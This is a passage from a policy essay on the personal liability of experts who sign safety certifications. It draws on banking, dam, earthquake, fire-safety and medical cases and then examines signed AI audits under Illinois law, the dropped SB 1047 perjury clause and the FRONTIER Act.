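American doctors almost always have malpractice insurance, and their premiums often depend more on their speciality and location than on their own record. They still practise defensively, probably because a lawsuit takes years and threatens their reputation. Indemnifying experts who sign safety claims would therefore not remove their incentive to act defensively.

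### What a defensive safety assessor would do

A safety assessor could respond to personal risk in much the same way, most simply by demanding needless tests. Before the American rule on naming partners, audit firms warned that worried partners would carry out unnecessary procedures and consult colleagues too often. A bridge assessor might ask for a third set of calculations when two already agree. For an AI model, the assessor might order hundreds more tests for a well-known hazard, because omitting them would look bad in court, and neglect an unfamiliar hazard that nobody would expect them to test for.

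Assessors can easily protect themselves by hedging. "We found no evidence of dangerous behaviour in the tests described in Annex B" is safer for the assessor than "we think this model is safe to release". The hedged wording can also be more honest, since readers can see from its precise limits what nobody has checked. It becomes defensive when the assessor has an opinion on the main question and leaves it out.

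An assessor who refuses a novel design is like a doctor who avoids a complicated patient. If a familiar steel bridge fails, the assessor who approved it can point to a long record and an accepted standard. An assessor who approves a new composite deck has neither, even if the composite is safer. Rejecting a good design also attracts far less attention than approving a bad one. Some experts may stop offering to sign at all.

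This kind of caution can be worthwhile. Suppose delaying an AI model for more testing costs $20 million and an accident costs $10 billion. The delays would pay for themselves even if only one in 500 prevented an accident. A heart patient's unnecessary scan has no comparable benefit to strangers. But the calculation holds only if the extra testing can find the problem and people still take the assessor's objections seriously, which they may not after 50 false alarms.

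### Britain's Senior Managers regime

British banking is a closer match than medicine for what some people propose for AI companies, because its rules make named executives answerable for how a large organisation manages risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators punished very few senior bankers. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that bankers could avoid blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to a collective decision. In response, the Senior Managers regime was introduced in March 2016.

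Under the regime, a bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), must approve the manager before they start the job. If the bank then breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began.

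The duty is a form of process accountability, and the case of Carlos Abarca shows how it works. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that had been part of Lloyds and still used Lloyds' computer systems. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform. Sabis, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and would run it. The data moved successfully, but the platform failed immediately. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

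In December 2022 the regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis properly. He had not made sure that the bank kept reassessing Sabis's ability to do the work, or that it got enough assurance that Sabis was ready. Sabis had given written confirmation, but this relied partly on what its own suppliers expected to be able to do, and the PRA thought Abarca should have questioned it more closely.

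The decision gives other managers a useful lesson, because executives can easily read a supplier's assurance and ask what supports it. Abarca's failure resembles that of the Nimrod's independent adviser, who endorsed reports without reading them. But the PRA acted against Abarca only after a very public failure, and five years later. As with the Hyatt engineers, probably nobody would have examined his work if nothing had gone wrong, so even under a standard that judges the process, being held to account depends partly on luck.

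The regime's wider effect is harder to measure. In a PRA evaluation published in December 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Many managers probably know their responsibilities better now. But banks have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the regime. The regime covered every British bank from the same day, so researchers have no obvious comparison group like the one Cunningham and her colleagues used for auditors. The small number of fines could mean either that managers have become more careful or that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

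Banks have also complained about paperwork and slow approvals. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. The regulators wanted to give banks longer to seek approval for someone covering a sudden vacancy, and planned to make their first changes in 2026. The Treasury proposed requiring advance approval for fewer roles, which would need legislation. Managers would still have to take reasonable steps, but with fewer checks before they started, the regime would rely more on the threat of punishment afterwards.

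## Whether liability changes who takes the role

Most of the evidence on auditors and doctors concerns people who already have the job. Liability can also change who wants the job. If it deters careless experts, the remaining signatories will be better, but if it deters anyone with a good career to lose, they may be worse.

### When an expert accepts

Suppose experts agree to sign a safety claim only if the fee exceeds the insurance premium plus the expected personal loss. This condition is *F > P + qL*, where *F* is the fee, *P* is the premium, *q* is the chance that somebody takes action against the expert, and *L* is what the expert would then lose personally.

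Suppose an expert receives a $50,000 fee for endorsing a safety claim and pays a $10,000 premium for liability insurance. An established expert might also have $2 million to lose in savings and future earnings that no insurer would cover. Who takes the role then depends on how accurately courts and regulators find fault.

| | Chance of being pursued | Personal loss | Premium plus expected loss | Decision |
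|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault found accurately** | | | | |
| Careful expert | 0.5% | $2 million | $20,000 | Accepts |
| Careless expert | 3% | $2 million | $70,000 | Declines |
| **Anyone blamed after a bad outcome** | | | | |
| Careful expert | 2.5% | $2 million | $60,000 | Declines |
| Careless expert | 2.5% | $2 million | $60,000 | Declines |
| Someone with little to lose | 2.5% | $200,000 | $15,000 | Accepts |

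When courts find fault accurately, liability keeps out only careless experts. When courts blame whoever signed, established experts leave, whether careful or careless, and the job goes to someone with little to lose. That person might be a brilliant young engineer, but the threat of liability doesn't make that more likely. Paying more doesn't solve this, because a fee of $65,000 would bring back the careless experts along with the careful ones.

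The model leaves out duty and prestige, which also lead people to take these jobs. Many people also fear ruin more than multiplying the probability of a loss by its size would suggest. Careful work takes longer, so the careful expert earns less per hour from the same fee. Careless experts may not know that they are careless, and would then estimate their own risk at 0.5 per cent and accept. Experts who refuse may also lose other work from the client.

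The chance of being pursued depends on the system as well as the expert. A careful engineer who faces a 0.5 per cent risk for certifying a sound dam might face 5 per cent for a doubtful one. The expected cost of signing for the doubtful dam would be $110,000, so the engineer would turn it down. People could then infer that the dam may be unsafe, which they couldn't do if the engineer turned down every dam.

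### Two declarations for a dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. It released a wave of mining waste that killed 270 people, most of them employees or contractors of the mine's owner, Vale. (Brazilian courts count 272 deaths, because two victims were pregnant.) The dam was 86 metres high and held about 12 million cubic metres of waste, according to MPMG, the state prosecutors' office. Its builders had raised it in stages, resting each new level partly on the waste behind the last one. This method is cheap, but it makes the dam depend on the strength of the waste. Wet waste can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction, and the dam can then collapse.

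Brazil had tightened its rules after another dam collapse, at Mariana in 2015, killed 19 people. Owners had to file regular declarations of stability, signed by both themselves and an outside auditor. The National Mining Agency used these declarations to decide which dams to inspect first, so if one was false, inspectors would visit other dams first.

The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group, signed two declarations for the Brumadinho dam, in June and September 2018. (TÜV Rheinland, which certified the PIP breast implants, is a separate company.) The *Relatório Final*, by a commission of Brazil's federal comptroller's office (CGU), examines how the subsidiary reached its conclusion. The dispute was about the dam's safety factor, which is 1 when a structure is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for a sudden load that left the water no time to drain. The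 usual minimum was 1.3, but they then adopted a minimum of 1.05.

An engineer at Potamos, another consultancy, told the police that he had found nothing like 1.05 anywhere in the world. He said he had phoned Makoto Namba, who signed the declarations for TÜV SÜD, and that Namba told him the dam would not have passed otherwise. The engineers also attached conditions to the certificate, according to a BBC report that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summarises. One was that there be no explosions near the site, though mines routinely use explosives.

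In TÜV SÜD's defence, the commission accepted that the Brazilian code in force at the time let the auditor choose the minimum for liquefaction. It also accepted that TÜV SÜD had used more cautious assumptions than earlier auditors, which partly explains its low result. But it thought such a low result should have made the engineers more worried about the dam, and that they had instead invented a technical reason to pass it. It called the declarations fraudulent and proposed fining two TÜV SÜD companies about 22.8 million reais in total. Like the Missouri court in the Hyatt case, it said the offence would have been the same if the structure had never failed.

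TÜV SÜD maintains that the declarations were legitimate and that the dam was stable when it issued them.

### Why the engineers signed

TÜV SÜD's staff had doubts well before they signed. Fox News (2019) published translations of their emails, including one from May 2018 about the liquefaction studies that read, "everything points that it won't pass".

They also knew they might lose Vale's work if the dam failed its review. Prosecutors said that an earlier auditor, Tractebel, had refused to certify it and that Vale then stopped using the firm for regular inspections, according to Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*. In the emails that CGU examined, one TÜV SÜD employee described Vale's use of another contract as "black mail". Another asked whether Vale would keep bringing in new companies until one gave it a favourable result. Prosecutors alleged that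 Vale executives had pressed Namba to sign or risk losing the contract, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

TÜV SÜD told the comptroller that changing auditors was normal commercial practice and that its replacement of Tractebel was not retaliation. *Brazil’s Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* reports that after the engineer, Namba, told the police about the pressure, Vale blamed him and argued in court that he had incriminated only himself.

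Suppose that, in the illustration, the client will withdraw $100,000 of other work if the expert refuses. Signing is now worth $150,000, which exceeds the careful engineer's expected cost of $110,000, so the engineer signs for the doubtful dam they would otherwise have turned down. To prevent this, liability has to outweigh everything the client can take away, and the client's threat is more immediate and more certain than prosecution.

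Tractebel's refusal was just the kind that liability is supposed to encourage. It achieved nothing because Vale could hire someone else.

### The trials in 2026

State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2020. Eleven had worked for Vale, including its former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, and five for TÜV SÜD, including Namba. The prosecutors argued that all 16 knew the dam was unacceptably dangerous and accepted the risk that people would die, which Brazilian law can treat as intentional homicide rather than negligence.

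The case has moved slowly. The Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts, ruled that it belonged in the federal courts and had to start again (Brito and Boadle, *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*). Hearings began on 23 February 2026, with 15 people and the two companies as defendants, according to the regional federal court (TRF6, 2026). Schvartsman was not among them because a court had dismissed the case against him in 2024, but the Superior Court of Justice revived it on 7 April 2026 (Agência Brasil, 2026). In June the same court rejected appeals by four engineers from the two companies to end the cases against them (Correio da Manhã, 2026). Three of the four were from TÜV SÜD (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*).

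TRF6's court calendar, *TESTEMUNHAS AGOSTO DE 2026 À SETEMBRO DE 2027* (2026), schedules Namba's questioning for 20 August 2027. The judge will wait until the hearings end to decide whether to send the defendants to a jury, according to *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years* (Costa, 2026).

TÜV SÜD also faces proceedings in Germany. Victims and Brazilian municipalities are suing it in Munich. After a three-day hearing in May 2026, the court planned to take technical evidence and hear witnesses, according to the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). Nascimento (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, that the engineers who certified the dam are to give evidence in Munich. Munich prosecutors have been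 considering a criminal complaint since October 2019, according to ECCHR, one of the groups that filed it, in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the prosecutors expect to finish investigating by early 2027.

The Mariana case took even longer. *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, 2026) reports that an appeal court convicted the dam's operator, Samarco, and three former managers in September 2026, almost eleven years after the collapse. Samarco's owners, Vale and BHP, remain acquitted.

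No court has yet decided whether the people who signed at Brumadinho committed a crime, so engineers considering auditing a dam cannot learn much from these cases about how accurately Brazilian courts find fault. But they can see that a signatory may spend eight years or more as a suspect or defendant. Even an innocent person would lose much of a career in that time, so an accurate verdict alone would not reassure a careful expert.

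### The auditors who stopped signing

Within weeks of the collapse, auditors became much less willing to sign. TÜV SÜD said in February 2019 that it would stop certifying Vale's tailings dams, the structures that hold back mining waste. That month another consultancy, Walm, declined to declare Vale's Sul Superior dam stable, and the authorities evacuated about 500 people from the area below it.

The next round of declarations was due at the end of March. Afterwards, the National Mining Agency listed 56 dams without a valid declaration of stability and ordered their operators to stop adding waste. MPMG went to court over some of the dams on the list.

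Dozens of dams are unlikely to have become unstable in six months, so much of the change must have been in what people were prepared to sign. Not all 56 cases were refusals by frightened auditors, though. Some owners had sent the agency nothing. Auditors had also begun to use stricter assumptions, and a few dams were probably assessed honestly for the first time.

Auditors' fear of liability may well have improved safety here. A dam without a declaration must stop operating, so even a selfish refusal to sign made people living below a dangerous dam safer, because the mine stopped adding waste to it. Refusal works less well when inaction is dangerous. An old dam needs monitoring and repair whether or not the mine is working, and somebody competent has to take responsibility for that. If the best engineers refuse that responsibility, the people below may be worse off.

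### The scientists of L'Aquila

Italy's Major Risks Commission advises the government on natural disasters. By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the town of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by unofficially predicting a large one. On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met in the town with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department. The experts considered a major earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. But in a television interview recorded before the meeting, De Bernardinis said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the small tremors were releasing energy.

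On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families usually slept outside after a strong tremor but stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. The judge criticised them for analysing the risk superficially, but many scientists abroad thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, who had not been a defendant, resigned the next day along with other senior members, saying that they could not work calmly under such conditions.

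In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the false reassurance and reduced his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

The appeal court assigned fault more precisely than the trial judge had, by separating a cautious scientific opinion from an official's careless description of it. But in the two years between the rulings, experts had to decide whether to serve when it looked as if courts would blame anyone who had taken part.

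Members of such commissions work part-time for little or no pay. The acceptance model predicts that nobody would serve without a fee, yet eminent people did, presumably out of public duty. That sense of duty can disappear quickly when people think the state has treated their colleagues unfairly, and a higher fee might not restore it.

The resignations are weak evidence of a lasting shortage of experts. Resigning the day after a shocking verdict is partly a protest, and nobody has shown that the commission's later advice was worse. Residents also learned nothing from the resignations about the next earthquake, because the scientists stopped advising on every risk, whereas Tractebel had declined to certify a particular dam.

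### Fire assessors after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire spread up the highly flammable cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders then became nervous about other flats, since a buyer might face a huge bill for replacing dangerous cladding. In December 2019 the surveyors' professional body, RICS, and the lenders' trade associations introduced a form called EWS1, on which a qualified person reports on a building's external walls.

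If the walls contained significant combustible material, the form required a fire safety specialist to choose between B1, meaning the risk was low enough to leave the wall alone, and B2, meaning the wall needed work. In January 2020 the government advised owners of blocks of any height to check their walls, and lenders began asking for the form on far more buildings. Press reports that year put the number of suitably qualified fire engineers at fewer than 300.

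Many of those engineers could not get insurance. After Grenfell, insurers sharply raised the price of professional indemnity cover and often excluded fire safety claims altogether, so a small firm that signed a form for a modest fee could face a claim for recladding a whole block. Many firms turned the work down, and owners of safe flats waited months to sell.

Insurers can drive out good experts even where courts are accurate. In the illustration, if the premium rises from $10,000 to $45,000, the careful expert's total cost is $55,000, which is more than the fee. The expert's competence and legal position haven't changed, but the insurer cannot tell careful assessors from careless ones, so it charges them all for the risk of the group.

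These refusals were mostly useless to lenders as warnings, because they reflected the engineer's insurance rather than the condition of the wall. An engineer whose policy excluded cladding had to turn down both a brick-faced block with a few combustible panels and a tower wrapped in the material that burned at Grenfell.

The government responded in November 2020 by announcing funding to train up to 2,000 more assessors, and in September 2022 by launching a state-backed indemnity scheme for qualified assessors who could not get cover elsewhere. The scheme's effect is hard to judge because RICS had already narrowed the range of buildings that needed a form and some lenders had relaxed their requirements. Demand for assessments had also risen so suddenly that there would have been a queue even with cheap insurance. But creating the scheme suggests that the government saw the loss of insurance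 as a real obstacle.

State backing reduces the assessor's incentive to be careful, as any indemnity can. In this case there was little incentive to preserve, because assessors without cover were not signing more carefully, and many were not signing at all.

### The few engineers who can inspect a reservoir

Under the Reservoirs Act 1975, only engineers appointed by a minister to a special panel may design or inspect large reservoirs in England. The Institution of Civil Engineers assesses the candidates, and appointments last five years. An independent panel engineer must inspect each high-risk reservoir at least once every ten years. The appointment is personal, so a consultancy can't simply send a different employee.

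In August 2019 part of a spillway collapsed at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire during heavy rain, and about 1,500 people had to leave Whaley Bridge, the town below. Nobody died. David Balmforth, a former president of the Institution of Civil Engineers, reviewed reservoir safety for the government and warned that the system depended on a small and ageing group of engineers.

Personal liability may be one reason too few younger engineers join the panels, but there are other good explanations. Britain has built few large dams in recent decades, so engineers have had little chance to gain the experience the panels require. Qualifying takes many years, and engineers can often earn more elsewhere. Nobody has separated these causes, so the shortage is weak evidence that liability deters them. It does show how fragile the supply of signatories can be. The most senior panel has only a few dozen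 members, so losing even five would matter.

Under this system, the owner has to carry out any measure that the inspecting engineer recommends "in the interests of safety", and the Environment Agency can enforce this. The auditors at Brumadinho could not compel the owner in this way. TÜV SÜD told the Brazilian comptroller (CGU) that it had made 17 safety recommendations and that Vale had failed to follow many of them. CGU replied that the engineers should have withheld the declaration until Vale acted, because an owner who already has the declaration has little reason to spend money on the recommendations.

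This suggests that giving experts the authority to require repairs could attract careful ones without weakening their liability. An engineer who can make the owner fix a fault is less likely to face a claim over it. In the model, more authority lowers *q*, especially for people who are good at finding faults.

### How many doctors leave

The best measurements of how liability affects the supply of professionals come from American medicine, because states changed their malpractice laws at different times. *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services* (Kessler, Sage and Becker, 2005) uses counts of doctors from 1985 to 2001 to compare states that capped damages or passed similar reforms with states that did not. Three years after a reform, states had 3.3 per cent more doctors than they would otherwise have had.

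Several details fit the acceptance model. The effect was larger among doctors outside group practices, who bear more of the cost of insurance, and in most of the specialities with high premiums. It came more from doctors starting or retiring than from doctors moving between states. Doctors who have trained and built up a list of patients will put up with a lot before they leave, but a small change can sway someone choosing a career or thinking about retirement.

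Later studies have been less favourable to the idea. In *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (2007), Matsa found that caps had no effect on the number of doctors available to the average American, but increased the number of rural specialists by 10 to 12 per cent. In *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016), Paik, Black and Hyman studied the same nine states as in their work on defensive medicine and found no evidence that caps had increased the total number of doctors or the number in most high-risk specialities.

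Liability therefore seems to have a small effect on the number of doctors, and perhaps none in most places. The effect may be larger where doctors are scarce. A rural surgeon has fewer patients to spread a fixed premium across, and a reservoir engineer who inspects a handful of dams a year is in a similar position. But doctors can insure against almost all damages and rarely face prison, so experts who fear a homicide charge might respond much more strongly, which studies of damages caps can't test.

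These studies count doctors without showing whether the better or the worse ones leave. *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert and colleagues, 2019) comes closer. It followed 480,894 American doctors, about 2 per cent of whom had two or more paid claims between 2003 and 2015 and accounted for 39 per cent of all the claims. Doctors with five or more claims had 45 per cent higher odds of giving up medicine than doctors with none, so liability does remove some of the people it should. However, more than nine in ten doctors with five or more claims kept practising. This group also had more than twice the odds, compared with doctors with no claims, of moving into solo practice, where colleagues are less likely to notice mistakes.

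The filter is weak partly because the system finds fault only moderately well. Studdert and a different group of colleagues had experienced doctors review 1,452 closed claims for *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006). Patients received money in 73 per cent of the claims where reviewers found an injury caused by a mistake, and in 28 per cent of those where they found no mistake. American malpractice law therefore falls between the two halves of the table. It finds fault much more accurately than blaming whoever was present would, but a careful doctor still has reason to worry. Careful experts would have more reason to worry in a new field, where courts have no accepted practice to judge them against.

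### Telling a warning from a shortage

When an expert declines a job, the regulator needs to know whether the problem is the system or the terms of the work. The easiest way to tell is to check whether the expert still accepts similar jobs. An auditor who signs for nine dams and declines the tenth has probably found something wrong with the tenth. If the auditor declines all ten, the regulator should look at the insurance market and the courts. The expert's reasons also help. Another engineer can check whether "the safety factor is 1.09", while "our policy excludes this work" is about the terms of the work and not the dam.

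The regulator can ask these questions only if it hears about the refusal. When a listed company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, American securities law requires the company to tell the public within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then writes a letter saying whether the company's version is accurate. Under a similar rule for dams, Vale would have had to report that it was replacing Tractebel and why, and TÜV SÜD's engineers would have known that the agency was already looking at the dam.

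A stronger remedy is to stop the client from choosing the signatory. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

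The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. But the improvement did not require more honest auditors or the threat of ruinous penalties. Many of the same firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully when clients could no longer punish them for it.

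## Who signs for the safety of AI systems today

Frontier developers mostly choose and pay the outsiders who check their models, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment. No American law now in force requires these outsiders to sign for their findings. Illinois will require it starting in 2028, and a more ambitious bill is before Congress.

### The signed audit in Illinois

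Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

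The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report must carry "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

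The lead auditor therefore vouches for compliance. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer can pass the audit with a framework that promises little, as long as it follows that framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the Act. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but an auditor who signs a careless or even dishonest report faces none. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their existing rights alone. Someone injured by a model could still sue the auditor for negligence, but would have to show that the auditor owed them a duty when certifying the company's paperwork. An accountant who led the audit might also have to answer to a licensing board, but the Act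 requires only competence, and a computer scientist would usually have no licence to lose.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and need not explain a change of auditor. Vale could have replaced Tractebel without breaking these rules. The main check on a bad audit is publicity, since the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

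### The perjury clause that California dropped

California came close to adopting a much tougher sign-off requirement. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Early versions required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. Perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years in prison.

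Opponents, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was largely right, because people do not commit perjury by stating what they sincerely believe. But California's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, so an executive who signed "we have complied" without checking would have risked committing perjury. Cardozo took much the same view of accountants who certify books they have not checked.

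In August 2024 a committee of the state assembly removed the perjury clause as part of amendments that adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions. An executive would still have signed an annual statement of compliance, which also had to describe how they had verified it, including which materials they had reviewed. This was arguably better than the threat of prison, because a signatory who had read nothing would have had to admit it or make something up. The amended bill also set civil penalties for auditors who knowingly made a material misrepresentation, which Illinois's law does not do.

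Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it chose which models to cover by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The perjury clause had been removed more than six weeks earlier, so it cannot have been the reason. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires neither an audit nor a signed certificate.

### The two signatures in the FRONTIER Act

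Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with supporters from both parties. He and his colleagues drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside reviewer, each with a named person who signs. The largest developers would need both.

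| | Lead auditor | Lead assessment partner |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | Any competent and independent third party | A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
| Reviews developers with | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
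| Main question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards good enough? |
| Sanction in the bill for bad work | None | The organisation can lose its licence |

The clause on the lead auditor's signature is the same as the one in Illinois, word for word. The lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official at the IVO, has to certify four things:

- The report is accurate and leaves out no material information.
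- The IVO was qualified to do the assessment.
- The IVO has no conflicts of interest.
- The assessment followed the government's regulations.

Three of these are about the IVO and how it worked, and none is a claim that the model is safe. The first is broader than it looks, because the partner certifies that the report *is* accurate, not just that they believe it is. An assessor who relied in good faith on a developer's mistaken test results would have certified something untrue. Professional indemnity insurers often exclude guarantees of this kind.

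An IVO gives its judgment about safety in a separate document from its report. Suppose it delivers a report on 1 March that recommends stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The developer has until 15 March to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department, along with the name and telephone number of the person who signed it.

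A week is a short time to judge a new safeguard, though the IVO will already know the company well. A more serious problem is that the IVO may have to give its opinion on measures the developer has only planned. Brazil's comptroller criticised TÜV SÜD for declaring the Brumadinho dam stable before Vale had acted on its recommendations. Under the bill, an IVO that later finds the measures inadequate must issue a further report within seven days. If it thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who, unlike the IVO, can suspend the model.

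The person who signs the opinion must also judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might speed up drug research but have a small chance of helping somebody release a dangerous virus. Biologists and security experts can try to estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to say how large a speedup would justify it. The bill therefore has an outside expert certify the kind of decision about acceptable risk that a European railway would have to make itself after reading its assessor's report.

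### Whom the immunity covers

The bill bars lawsuits against a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

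The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Under that law, a person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit, so recklessness alone is not enough. An assessor who endorsed a report without reading it, as QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, would probably be safe from a lawsuit unless the victims could also prove a wrongful purpose.

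Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, businesses that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue an IVO that had deliberately lied about the model. On a literal reading, the immunity applies only to harm that reaches the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. If an accident did little damage to property, the people hurt could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the IVO if there were 40 of them, but not if there were 400.

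The person who signs may have less protection than the organisation. The bill gives immunity to "an IVO" and does not mention its partners or employees. The 2005 law protects employees and agents as well as companies, so a court might conclude that Congress knew how to cover individuals and chose not to. A court could instead decide that Congress cannot have meant to let victims get around the immunity by suing the partner. Until a court settled the point, lead assessment partners would probably ask the IVO to indemnify them. The IVO might then have to pay for a claim that nobody could have brought against it directly.

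A specialist firm that does part of an assessment must "stand in the place of" the IVO, but the bill specifies only the obligations that follow, so it is also unclear whether subcontractors have any immunity. Lead auditors, who check only compliance, have no immunity unless another law provides it. They would therefore be easier to sue than an IVO, though their work would be less closely linked to any accident.

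The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but sets no fine for it. The bill's fines for breaking the assessment rules, which can reach $1 million a day, apply only to developers. A partner who lied in a report to the Under Secretary could still be prosecuted under the general law against deceiving federal agencies, as Andrew Siemaszko was over the Davis-Besse reactor.

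### Losing the licence

The main threat to an IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO had misled the government about its methods, departed from them in an important way, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out.

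This is close to outcome accountability, because an IVO that worked carefully but missed a hazard nobody else had foreseen would apparently lose its licence. It could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, as some named audit partners seem to have done. The sanction also applies only to the organisation. A professional engineer who loses a licence cannot seal drawings for a new employer in the same state, but a lead assessment partner whose IVO had closed could join another one, unless the Under Secretary's regulations prevented it.

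### Support, criticism and the state of the bill

Obernolte argues that the bill protects Americans from catastrophic risk and gives developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for that purpose. Neither the sponsors nor Fathom has emphasised the immunity. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes the bill for the public, does not mention the immunity.

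Jim Germer welcomed the bill as a step forward but thought it repeated an old mistake in accounting. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. This is a fair criticism of the current bill, which would require developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years. It would not require developers to record their reasons for releasing a model at the time they decide to release it, so an assessor who arrives months later may have to rely on people's memories.

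The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. The sponsors' summary lists Illinois's law among those the bill targets, so the federal sign-off could replace the Illinois one before any auditor has signed under the state law. That looks unlikely to happen soon. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

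### Anthropic's bill and the White House accord

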